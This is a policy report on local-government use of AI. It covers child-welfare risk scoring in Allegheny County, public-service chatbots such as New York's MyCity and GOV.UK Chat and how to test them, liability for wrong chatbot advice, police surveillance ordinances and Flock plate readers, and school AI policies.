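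### Allegheny County's screening tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports possible child neglect, the tool gives call screeners a score from 1 to 20, based on data such as birth, Medicaid, mental health and jail records, according to an Associated Press story published by the Pulitzer Center. The screeners then decide whether to send an investigator.

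Allegheny County's current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool's score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The county's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) states more precisely that the tool predicts whether the child will later enter foster care. That outcome is partly the child welfare agency's own decision. If the agency has watched poor families more closely in the past, the model may score them higher for that reason alone.

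The Associated Press found that child-welfare models of this kind use race, poverty, disability and family size as risk factors, directly or by proxy. It also reported that the US Justice Department was investigating whether the county's tool discriminated against disabled people and other groups. The county told the press that it knew of no concerns about these variables from past evaluations or community feedback, according to the Pittsburgh radio station WESA (2023). The Justice Department does not appear to have published any findings.

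The evaluations seem to disagree. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises one that the county commissioned from Stanford researchers. They compared about 31,000 children from before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. In the later period, screeners sent investigators to more high-risk families and fewer low-risk ones, and fewer children were later removed from home. The summary also reports that the gap in removals between Black and white children disappeared, but does not mark that result as statistically significant. The later period included the pandemic and other changes in county policy, so the tool may not explain all of these differences.

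*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that the tool alone would have made more racially unequal decisions than the county's workers did. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because Stanford's team studied how decisions changed once workers had the tool, while Stapleton and colleagues asked what would have happened if nobody had overruled it.

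The best evidence on tools like this comes from a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in another county, in Colorado, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Teams of social workers could see a similar score for a randomly chosen group of reported families. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The workers did not simply follow the score, and notes from their meetings suggest that it helped them focus on what had changed in a family.

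The trial calls for some caution because it is part of a research programme led by the tool's developers, but Grimon and Mills registered their plan in advance and measured harm with hospital records. Their evidence on race is weaker, since only 4% of the children were Black. Allegheny County cites an earlier version of the paper as showing a significant drop in hospitalisation disparities, but in the February 2026 version Grimon and Mills report that the reductions in disparities in harm were not statistically significant.

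The county also has a model that ranks people for housing help. It replaced a questionnaire that researchers had criticised as racially biased, and it gives similar scores across racial groups. Even so, *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) found no evidence that racial gaps in who received services had narrowed, which a test of the scores alone would not have shown. The study attributes this result partly to eligibility rules and partly to a separate survey that staff use for people whose data is poor.

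### Whether to build such systems at all

Smart Check is evidence that testing can work. The city found bias in its first model before using it, and stopped the second version after about three months. But the second version had passed the tests on past cases, and nearly every official reviewer had approved it. Only the live trial showed that it was no better than the caseworkers. A city that skips the live trial, or treats a completed impact assessment as proof that a system is safe, could easily put a similar model into permanent use.

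People also disagree about whether Amsterdam should have built the model at all. De Zwart thinks it is wrong to judge applicants by other people's past behaviour, and suggested that the city look instead for residents who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, suggests preventing fraud in the first place. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that abandoning the model meant returning to caseworkers with biases of their own.

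Berkers is right that the old process also needs fixing, but fixing it does not require a risk model. One small trial cannot show that every welfare model will fail, and the Colorado results suggest that scores can help experienced staff with a decision they have to make anyway. Child-protection teams can't visit every family, and failing to visit one where a child is in danger can be fatal. A welfare office has more alternatives, such as simpler forms or a phone call about a missing document. It should try those first, and build a model only if it can identify a failure in current practice that the model would correct.

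Amsterdam has several times postponed a promised report on bias among its caseworkers. *Afdoening motie 780*, a letter to the council that the city drafted in 2024, also describes a plan to add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. The city could compare the two to learn how often caseworkers suspect the wrong people, without using an algorithm.

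## Running public-service chatbots

A chatbot answers residents directly, so one mistake can reach many people before anyone at city hall notices. Residents have good reason to trust an official website, and many ask because they don't know the rule.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

Suppose a restaurant owner asks whether she can keep part of her waiters' tips. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the British government's chatbot handles a question, and a city chatbot built on a language model, the kind of AI that writes text, can work in much the same way:

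1. Before launch, software splits the official web pages into short sections and indexes them by meaning.
2. When a question arrives, a filter blocks inappropriate requests. The language model then classifies the question, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or something the guidance can answer.
3. The software retrieves the sections closest in meaning to the question, giving preference to current ones.
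4. The model writes an answer from these sections. Its instructions are to use nothing else and to link to its sources.
5. A second filter checks the answer before the owner sees it.

Chatbots can fail when their information is out of date. Benny the Brick, the chatbot in Athens, Ohio, updates its information only once a week. During an armed standoff in August 2025, residents asked it whether there was an active shooter and whether the university was locked down, but it couldn't answer, according to the Athens Independent's *Athens chatbot helps some users, frustrates others*. Neither the city's website nor the chatbot mentioned the weekly updates.

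Retrieval can also miss an exception. LITRG, a British group that advises people on low incomes about tax, asked GOV.UK Chat whether someone who gives a house to a sister owes capital gains tax. The chatbot answered that no tax would be due, according to LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). But the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due.

A language model can also produce a rule that doesn't exist. The Open Data Institute, a British research body, tested general-purpose models on questions about UK public services. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the false answer that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Restricting a chatbot to official pages should make such errors rarer, but the model can still misstate what is on a page or fail to follow its instructions.

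Small differences in wording can also affect whether a chatbot gives a useful answer. Auditors for the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) asked the city's chatbot for "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" and got no useful answer. When they changed the last words to "5 year old kid", they got a detailed one. The auditors warned that this could disadvantage people who speak English as a second language. The city's own reports also recorded language problems that summer, but scores for each language are hard to find for any public chatbot.

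### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity Business website on October 16, 2023, according to the City of New York's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022*. The New York City Comptroller dates the site's chatbot to September. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 city web pages.

In March 2024, reporters tested New York City's chatbot with ordinary business questions. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) lists some of its answers, including that employers could take workers' tips, businesses could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. All of this is illegal in the city, with rare exceptions for vouchers. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) describes a test in April, when the chatbot said that an employer could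 fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment and that a restaurant could serve cheese with rat bites. The reporters chose their questions to probe for mistakes, so these tests can't show how often ordinary users got bad answers.

The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its disclaimer to warn visitors against using the answers as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes. Mayor Eric Adams argued that new technology improves by letting users find problems. That is a fair argument for a trial with volunteers who know they are testing a product, but shopkeepers looking up the law on a city website had not agreed to test one.

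In the summer of 2024 the city switched its MyCity chatbot from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024) reports that council member Jennifer Gutiérrez said at a hearing that September that people had still received inaccurate information the week before. The city's chief technology officer replied that staff had checked every time someone asked one of the questions in the press reports, and had found few other bad answers.

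The city widened the chatbot's scope in March 2025 to cover general city services. The New York City Comptroller's auditors then examined the chatbot's records for that summer and put some of the questions to it again. Its answers to identical questions still varied. In a sample of 48 questions that it should have answered, it failed to answer 23, including one about who the mayor was.

The city claimed that its chatbot was over 95% accurate. The auditors found that the city had divided by the wrong total, and that the correct figure for August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. They also doubted the underlying reports, which recorded no inconsistent answers that month.

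The auditors and the city also disagreed about user ratings. Of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August, 50 gave a thumbs-down. The auditors reported that 71% of ratings were negative, while the city compared the negative ratings with all the chatbot's answers and got about 2%. Neither figure measures accuracy, because people who rate answers aren't typical users, and users often can't tell when a confident answer is wrong.

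Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that he would close the chatbot to save money, calling it "functionally unusable" and putting its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building the chatbot's foundations cost nearly $600,000 and that its maintenance cost was unclear. If Mamdani meant a yearly cost, the city was paying about $38 per question, based on the roughly 2,200 questions users asked in those two summer months. Athens paid its website company $2,882.90 for roughly the first eight months of its much simpler chatbot, or about 70 cents per question.

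By February 4, 2026, the city had taken the chatbot down and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended". A member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the press reports and suggested closing it, so the 2024 tests had an effect nearly two years later.

### What other chatbots' evaluations measured

The British government tested GOV.UK Chat much more gradually. Staff first tried to break the system in three internal phases. About a dozen users then tried it, followed by an invited group of 1,000, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Two later public pilots had more than 10,000 users.

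Over these trials, accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance. Many of the answers graded inaccurate covered only part of the question. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope, partly because the team had taught it to ask for clarification of ambiguous questions.

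The chatbot opened to all users of the government's app in spring 2026. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that it handled more than 15,000 questions in its first seven weeks and performed as well as it had in the pilot. Even at 90% accuracy, up to about 1,500 of those answers may have been wrong or incomplete. LITRG's tests in May suggested that accuracy on tax questions was below 90%, though the sample was small. In one test, LITRG asked about someone with a £33,000 pension who had received a winter fuel payment. The chatbot began by saying that the person would not have to repay it, and mentioned only later that they would if other income took their total above £35,000.

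City governments publish less. Boston reported that 34.3% of feedback on its website's AI search was positive as of December 2025, compared with 10.9% for its ordinary search. This suggests that residents who left feedback preferred the AI summaries, but it doesn't show whether the summaries were accurate. Bill Maurer (2026), a dean at UC Irvine, criticizes cities for tracking "basic operational metrics" rather than whether chatbots help residents understand their rights. His university has received funding to develop better tests for city chatbots.

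### How to test a city chatbot

A city should draw its test questions at random from real phone calls, emails and website searches, after removing personal details. A vendor's questions will probably be clearer than the ones residents ask. The city should also write a separate set on subjects where a mistake would do serious harm, such as evictions, wages and benefit deadlines.

Some test questions should cover disputed policies. Route Fifty's *I tested 3 city AI chatbots. Here's what they actually do* (2026) reports that when asked what the city was doing about homelessness, Denver's chatbot, Sunny, asked for the address of the issue. It had apparently treated the question as a service request.

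The department responsible for each rule should write down the correct answer, with its exceptions, before anyone sees the chatbot's version. For the restaurant owner's question about tips, the labour-law staff might grade the answers like this:

| Grade | The chatbot's answer | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | No, with a link to the rule | The owner follows the law |
| Incomplete | No, without explaining that waiters may share tips among themselves | She may ban a lawful practice |
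| No answer | A message that it has no information | She phones the city |
| Harmful error | Yes | She breaks the law and her waiters lose money |

An overall accuracy score hides the difference between the last two rows. A city could accept a chatbot that fails to answer 10% of questions if it sends people to someone who can help, but it should not accept one that gives harmful answers to 2%.

The Alaska court system used 91 questions to test a chatbot on probate, the process of settling a dead person's estate. Some questions were about which form a person should file, according to an NBC News report in the AI Incident Database. Staff checked each answer, and the developer made corrections. After several rounds, the team cut the list to 15 questions for ongoing checks, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers.

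A short list of test questions can reveal that an update has broken something, but it can't show that errors are rare. A chatbot that gets 1% of its answers wrong has about a 5% chance of answering 300 random questions without a mistake, so a perfect score on 300 questions is still compatible with an error rate of about 1%. At 20,000 questions a month, that could mean 200 wrong answers. By the same reasoning, a perfect score on 15 questions is compatible with an error rate of about 18%.

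These limits apply separately to each language, because good results in English are weak evidence of good answers in Bengali. If staff need five minutes to check each answer, 300 questions take 25 hours in one language and 250 hours in ten. A city that doesn't have the staff time for this could offer the chatbot only in the languages it has tested, and give speakers of other languages a phone number with an interpreter. Testers should also ask some questions twice and include spelling mistakes, which would have exposed MyCity's inconsistency.

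The city should repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or the search software changes, and rerun the affected questions when a law changes. It can publish the questions, the grades and the number of harmful errors so that outsiders can check the work. New York gave its auditors only a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

### Who pays for wrong advice

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot said passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's date, even if they had already travelled. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

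In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. Christopher Rivers, a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

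The ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerns a private company. Residents usually have a weaker claim against a government than customers have against a company. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Staff gave him an outdated rule, and he lost six months of payments by following it. The US Supreme Court held that he could not recover the money, because wrong advice from an official does not entitle someone to a payment that Congress has not authorised.

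State courts are often just as strict with people who rely on a city's mistake. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the city had mistakenly approved a building taller than its zoning rules allowed. New York's highest court let the city revoke the approval, and the owner eventually had to remove 12 floors.

A resident has a better defence against criminal punishment. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of people who had refused to answer a state commission's questions after its chairman told them they had that right. It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer would count as an official's assurance, and a disclaimer would make it harder to argue that the resident reasonably relied on the answer.

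European law on bad advice from public bodies varies. English courts can hold a public body to a clear and unqualified promise, but a warning to check the guidance makes a promise qualified. A resident can also complain to the local government ombudsman, who can recommend compensation for bad advice from a council. German courts have long required officials to give correct and complete information, and a public body may owe damages when its officials carelessly fail to do so. These rules are largely untested for chatbots.

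Residents who follow a chatbot's wrong answer will often bear the loss. A restaurant owner who kept her waiters' tips on MyCity's advice would still owe them the money. Where state law allows, a city could reduce the loss by waiving its own fines for anyone who followed the chatbot's answer in good faith. It would also need to let users save a dated copy of the conversation, since few people will think to take a screenshot.

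### Compared with web search and the phone line

A chatbot that makes some errors could still help residents who would otherwise get worse information. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, tested ten general AI assistants on 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in the United States, Canada and Australia. The best assistant got 78% right, while five people who answered 150 of the questions with an ordinary search engine averaged 93%. The assistants averaged 66% on federal questions and 57% on local ones.

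These results probably understate what a good city chatbot can do now. The assistants had to search the whole web, and stronger models have since come out. Liu and colleagues also gave the five people unlimited time, while a resident in a hurry may give up or read the wrong page. Their most useful finding for a city is that 72% of the assistants' failures came from the search for information. Better-organised web pages would make that search easier and would also help people who never use the chatbot. Staff in Athens found from their chatbot's logs that residents most often wanted to pay traffic tickets, so they plan to make that page easier to find.

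Phone staff make mistakes too, though cities rarely publish how many. Auditors found that Denver's 311 line sometimes sent cases to the wrong agency, according to Colorado Politics. But a phone agent can ask follow-up questions, look up a case and notice that a caller is confused. Denver has nevertheless cut ten agent positions, nine of them vacant, and changed the line's hours. It now encourages people who need help outside those hours to use Sunny, the city's chatbot.

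Before making a change like that, a city could have testers put the same questions to the chatbot and the phone line and grade both sets of answers. Tang (2026), in *AI to Amplify Civic Participation*, recommends using AI to connect residents with the city workers who can solve their problems, not to replace them. In October 2026, New York City proposed requiring businesses that use automated customer service to let customers talk to a person (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). A city can adopt the same rule for its own chatbot, but it has to keep enough phone staff to answer the calls.

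## Controlling police use of AI surveillance

A wrong match in a police search can put a resident in jail, a more serious harm than the money she could lose because of a city chatbot's wrong answer. Even a correct match can show local police, and any agency that shares their data, which clinic or mosque she visited.

American councils control police use of AI surveillance with two kinds of ordinance. A ban forbids city staff to use a technology. An approval ordinance lets police use it once the council has agreed, and requires them to publish a use policy and to report annually. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, has written templates for both. *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024) is its template for an approval ordinance, and ACLU of Northern California's *Surveillance Toolkit* has a ban that a council can pass alone or insert into an approval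 ordinance. New York City's POST Act of 2020, which the City Council has since strengthened, is weaker because it makes police publish a policy for their surveillance tools but doesn't require the council's approval.

### How Oakland approves a police system

Oakland, California, uses both forms. Suppose its police want a drone that can follow a car. Under Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021), they would go through these steps:

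1. Before applying for a grant or asking for proposals, staff notify the chair of the Privacy Advisory Commission, which discusses the plan at its next meeting.
2. Staff write an impact report and a use policy. The report covers costs, possible bias, the alternatives they considered and the technology's record in other places. The policy specifies who may see the data, how long police keep it and who else can get it.
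3. The commission recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the policy. If it makes no recommendation within 90 days, staff can go to the council anyway.
4. The council holds a public hearing. It may approve the drone only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well.
5. Each year police report how they used the drone, with whom they shared data, what complaints they received and whether anyone broke the policy. If the council decides that the benefits no longer justify the costs, police must stop using it.

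Police can use surveillance technology without approval in a life-threatening emergency or at certain events with more than 10,000 people, but they have to report it afterwards.

The commission can only advise. In autumn 2025 it voted 4–2 against a $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety, which sells licence-plate readers, and a council committee then blocked the deal, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). The full council approved the contract in December, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025). Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal* reports a 7–1 vote and lists conditions the council added, including a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities, quarterly independent audits and a search for other vendors within 18 months.

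Seattle's council has also overruled its advisers. The Urbanist reports that it approved a police camera pilot in 2024 against the advice of the city's surveillance working group, and that the civil rights office had found little evidence that such cameras prevent gun violence. The council added more cameras a year later, before the evaluation it had made a condition of the pilot, according to Seattle City Council's *Council approves pair of public safety technology bills* (2025). In March 2026, however, the council voted unanimously for a 60-day pause on camera and plate-reader data collection tied to immigration enforcement or access to care, South Seattle Emerald reports in *Seattle City Council Passes Bills Limiting Immigration Inquiries, Surveillance Use* (2026).

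Studies that count how often councils refuse a system under these ordinances are hard to find, but the cases above suggest that review changes the terms of a purchase more often than it stops one. AI can also go unnoticed in a review. Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied Seattle's ordinance in 2019 and found that city employees sometimes failed to recognise that the tools they were describing relied on algorithms. Long reports can also slow the process. One of Seattle's first votes was delayed partly because each report ran to 150 pages, according to Government Technology.

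### Facial-recognition bans since 2019

San Francisco passed the first big-city ban on facial recognition in May 2019. Oakland and Somerville followed that summer, and Boston, Minneapolis, Portland, Oregon, and Portland, Maine, did so by early 2021. Oakland then widened its ban to cover voice and gait recognition and software that predicts crime. Most of these bans still appear to be in force. Austin restated its limits in February 2026 in the TRUST Act, a resolution that bars tools that use facial recognition, according to City Cast Austin.

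Other places have loosened their restrictions. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020 but allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. Virginia nearly banned it for local police in 2021, then replaced that law with permissive rules a year later. San Francisco kept its ban, but in 2024 its voters weakened the related ordinance on approving surveillance tools. Police there can now use most new surveillance tools for a year before submitting a policy, and can keep using them after that unless the Board of Supervisors passes an ordinance to stop them.

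In the European Union, cities have little control over this decision. The AI Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or stopping an imminent attack, and then only where national law permits it.

### How police got around the bans

Police in a city that bans facial recognition can ask a neighbouring force to run the search. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had done this at least five times and Austin officers at least 13 times. San Francisco police said their requests produced no matches and broke the ordinance, but the city imposed no penalty.

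Bans on facial recognition differ in how they treat results from other agencies. San Francisco's ban covers facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", so lawyers could dispute whether it applies to a result from another agency's computer. Oakland forbids staff to request or use facial recognition information from any source. Staff who receive a result they didn't ask for must report the incident to the commission and destroy the result, unless the law requires them to keep it because it could clear a suspect. Berkeley also bans requests, but its ordinance doesn't treat unsolicited evidence as a violation.

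A 2022 New Orleans ordinance let police submit a picture of a specific suspect in a violent crime to trained examiners, and required reports to the city council. From early 2023, police instead used a private network of more than 200 cameras, according to a Washington Post investigation published in May 2025. The cameras, run by a nonprofit called Project NOLA, compared the faces of passers-by with a watch list and sent alerts to officers' phones. Dozens of arrests followed, and police left the alerts out of their reports to the council. The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025, after the newspaper had begun asking about them.

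### False matches, and what police gain

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams and held him for about 30 hours because facial recognition software had matched a blurry shop video to his old driving-licence photo. In a 2024 settlement, the city paid him $300,000 and agreed not to arrest anyone based only on a match, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. By January 2025, the Washington Post had found eight such wrongful arrests in the United States. The true number is probably higher, since police often don't tell defendants that they used the software. Nobody can calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police have run.

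Plate readers also make mistakes. In 2020 police in Aurora, Colorado, held a woman and four girls on the ground, some of them in handcuffs, after a reader flagged her car as stolen. The stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana with the same plate number. Aurora later paid $1.9 million.

The best figures in favour of facial recognition come from London. The Metropolitan Police reports that its live cameras scanned over three million faces in the year to September 2025, led to 962 arrests and gave ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. The police compare clear images of faces with a limited watch list, and an officer checks each alert on the spot. The known American errors mostly came from searching millions of photographs for a match to a blurry face, which is much harder. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024) compared 268 American cities and linked police use of facial recognition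 to lower rates of violent crime, but cities that buy the software may differ from others in ways the study could not measure.

The research on plate readers is mixed. Cynthia Lum and colleagues randomly assigned patrols with readers to crime hot spots in two Virginia jurisdictions and reported in 2011 that the readers had no detectable effect on crime. Later work by Christopher Koper and Lum found signs that large deployments helped police solve more car thefts and robberies. Flock has claimed, based on a study, that its products help solve 10% of reported crime in the United States, but one of the academics who oversaw the study later voiced doubts about it. The readers clearly help in individual cases. A council should ask police how many cases depended on a reader for the first lead, and how many drivers they stopped by mistake.

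### Licence-plate readers and Flock

A Flock camera photographs every passing car, and software records the plate, time and place and alerts police if the plate is on a list of wanted vehicles. The records of all other cars stay on Flock's servers, typically for 30 days. A city can share its records with other agencies, and an officer can search cameras in thousands of cities at once by entering a plate and a reason.

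The data sharing turned many councils against Flock. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a Texas sheriff's officer had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said he was worried about her safety. That August Flock acknowledged pilot programmes with federal immigration agencies. Austin's contract had already ended in June, after a campaign that warned the cameras could be used to track abortion patients and immigrants, according to the digital-rights group EFF.

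In Pflugerville, a suburb of Austin, resident Sam Aly used a public-records request to find out who was searching the city's Flock cameras. *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (Petrovich, 2026) and *Flock cameras in Texas* (FOX 7 Austin) describe what followed. Records covering six months showed 459 outside organisations, some of them in other states, while Flock's website listed 78, all in Texas. City police had run 5,078 searches and outsiders 1,597,918, or more than 300 for every local one. Most of these were probably wide searches that covered many cities besides Pflugerville, so few of them may have concerned a local driver. But a council member said that staff had configured the system to block statewide and national sharing, and it happened anyway. The city manager had the lenses covered, and on August 25, 2026 the council voted unanimously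 to end the agreement.

Money also played a part in Texas. Runnels (2026), in *Texas funding freeze forces cities to address Flock use*, counted at least 900 cameras unplugged since the state cut funding, and 14 cities and counties that had dropped their contracts. Some of the councils that cancelled may have cared more about cost than privacy. In April, before the freeze, the city of Kyle voted 6–1 to seek up to $381,200 from the state for at least 38 cameras, although most residents who spoke objected, according to the Texas Observer.

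The simplest way for a city to stop using a surveillance system is to decline to renew the contract, as Fort Wayne, Indiana, did by 8 votes to 0 in August (Green, 2026, *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract*). But a later council can sign a new contract, so some cities have passed laws, such as Tempe's ban on all Flock-like cameras (De Young, 2026, *Tempe becomes first in Arizona to ban all Flock-like cameras*). The table compares four other measures.

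| City | Date in 2026 | What it prohibits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Bedford, Massachusetts | September | Turning the Flock cameras back on for now | Permanent rules, which the council still has to write |
| Bloomington, Indiana | October | Running plate readers, or searching or requesting other agencies' or companies' plate data | Access to recordings for criminal investigations |
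| Pflugerville, Texas | October | As planned in August, using high-risk systems without council approval | Any system the council approves |
| Providence, Rhode Island | December | Plate readers on city property | Readers on private land |

Bloomington's ordinance is the strictest of these because police cannot get around it by turning to a neighboring county. Askins (2026), in *Bloomington council votes 7–0 to ban license plate readers*, reports that it also bars city cameras with automated recognition or tracking if outsiders can access the data directly. The council would have to pass another ordinance before staff could use any permitted camera for facial recognition. An exception for criminal investigations passed 5–2, and opponents of the exception feared it would weaken the ban. The ordinance then went to the mayor. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote, according to Fitzgibbons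 (2026), in *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers*, and seven of the nine members had voted for the ordinance. The county sheriff and the state university's police can still use license plate readers in Bloomington.

Pflugerville's SAFE ("Secure, Accountable, Fair and Explainable") Act relies on approval requirements. Leh (2026), in *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*, describes it as tightening oversight of AI, surveillance tools and data sharing. In August the city had said the policy would require human judgment alongside a system's output, and public transparency and a council vote for high-risk systems such as plate readers. Texas's preemption clause on AI could give a vendor grounds to challenge parts of the act. A council vote also wouldn't have prevented the August problem, in which the approved settings apparently didn't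 work.

The mayor of Providence has vowed to veto the city council's ban on Flock cameras (Focal News, 2026, *Providence City Council Bans Flock Cameras*). Indianapolis councillors planned to propose their own Flock policy in December (Munn, 2026, *Indianapolis councilors propose Flock measure in response to public concern*).

### What makes a rule hold

A rule on police surveillance should cover the information police get from others as well as the technology they use themselves. If officers may not run a search, they should not be allowed to request one from another force, a company or a volunteer with cameras. Oakland's approval ordinance doesn't stop anyone from giving police evidence from surveillance technology for a criminal investigation. The city's facial-recognition ban overrides that clause, but a private plate-reader network could still use it to share data with police. A complete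 ban on outside information could also do harm, because a detective searching for an abducted child may need plate data from the next county within the hour. A narrow emergency exception, with a public report afterwards, would be safer than an exception for every criminal investigation.

Officers have less reason to break a rule if prosecutors can't use the resulting evidence. A city can forbid its police to use such evidence, as Oakland does for facial recognition, but it usually can't tell a state court what to admit. State legislatures can, and Maine's 2021 law on facial recognition bars courts from admitting results that police obtained illegally.

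A right to sue lets residents act when the council won't. In Oakland, anyone can ask a court to enforce the ordinance, and a person whom police surveilled illegally can collect at least $1,000 plus legal fees. A former privacy commissioner has sued, alleging that police broke their own data-sharing policies, according to Kurrant's *Oakland approves $2.25 million contract for citywide AI-powered cameras*. Loopholes can defeat such suits. Protesters sued San Francisco after police watched the 2020 demonstrations through a business district's cameras, but they lost in 2022 because police had used the same network once, before San Francisco's ordinance took effect.

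Annual reports mostly contain what police choose to disclose. The City of San Diego requires its reports to include violations and the results of any internal audits, but a department that never audits itself has no audit results to report. Seattle has a stronger check because its inspector general and city auditor also publish reviews, as City of Seattle's *CTO Quarterly Determination Reports* shows. In Italy, the national data-protection authority can punish the city itself. It stopped Como's facial-recognition cameras in 2020 and fined Trento €50,000 in 2024 over AI projects that analysed street video and sound.

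Residents can do a basic audit themselves, as Aly did. They can request the log of every search of the city's cameras, count the outside agencies in it, and compare them with the list that the city or vendor publishes. They should also ask for emails in which officers sent a suspect's photograph to another force, because a search run by that force won't appear in the city's log.

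## Setting AI policy for schools

Schools buy some software that monitors pupils, but most of their decisions about AI concern teaching. Pupils may pass a course without learning to write if a chatbot writes their essays, and teachers may fail pupils for honest work after wrongly accusing them of using one.

### Who decides, and what they have to settle

In most American districts, an elected school board sets policy and a superintendent carries it out. States increasingly tell boards what to cover, and Ohio required every district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026. In New York City, the mayor's schools chancellor writes the rules, but the Panel for Educational Policy votes on contracts. The panel was once seen as a rubber stamp but has been moving towards "co-governance", according to GovTech's *NYC Schools Advisory Panel Exerts Influence Over School Closures*.

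In Europe, ministries usually decide more of schools' AI policy. Estonia, for example, began a national programme in September 2025 to give upper-secondary pupils AI tools. The EU's AI Act bans most emotion-recognition software in schools. It also classes software that grades pupils or monitors tests for cheating as high-risk.

A school policy has to answer at least seven questions. In *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, New York City schools chancellor Kamar Samuels answers several of them for 2026–27. The table also includes the ban on companion chatbots from the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) and officials' statements on cheating from Gould's *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (2026).

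| Question | New York City's answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools, at what age? | No pupil-facing generative AI through eighth grade, and limited supervised use in high school | Phones and home computers |
| Pupil data | A privacy and security review of each tool, and a signed agreement with the vendor | Bias and teaching value, which the review doesn't yet cover |
| Homework and exams | The same penalties for AI cheating as for plagiarism | What counts as proof |
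| AI-detection software | A promise of clearer "detection mechanisms" | Which ones, and how often they are wrong |
| Companion chatbots | Banned in every grade | Apps on pupils' own phones |
| Monitoring software | No AI for "behavior monitoring" | Whether this covers software that scans for signs of self-harm |
| Sexual deepfakes of pupils | No procedure in the AI policy, though general harassment rules apply | Who does what on the first day |

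### New York City changes its mind

New York City blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023, about five weeks after its release. A spokesperson argued that ChatGPT "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills", Fox News reports. The block was mild, since any school could request access. Los Angeles and other large districts also blocked ChatGPT, according to Education Week (2023). In May, New York's schools chancellor at the time, David Banks, wrote in Chalkbeat that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked the technology's potential, and he encouraged schools to use it.

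The department took almost three more years to publish its first AI guidelines, and in the meantime the argument moved to contracts. In October 2025 the panel declined to approve some AI contracts, according to NYC Public School Parents (2025), a blog by campaigners who opposed them. Another contract failed in April 2026, at a meeting where both student members of the panel spoke against expanding AI, NYC Public School Parents (2026) reports. In August the panel rejected a $1.65 million Oracle contract for personnel systems that officials had called critical, amid scepticism about data privacy and AI spending, according to a Chalkbeat newsletter.

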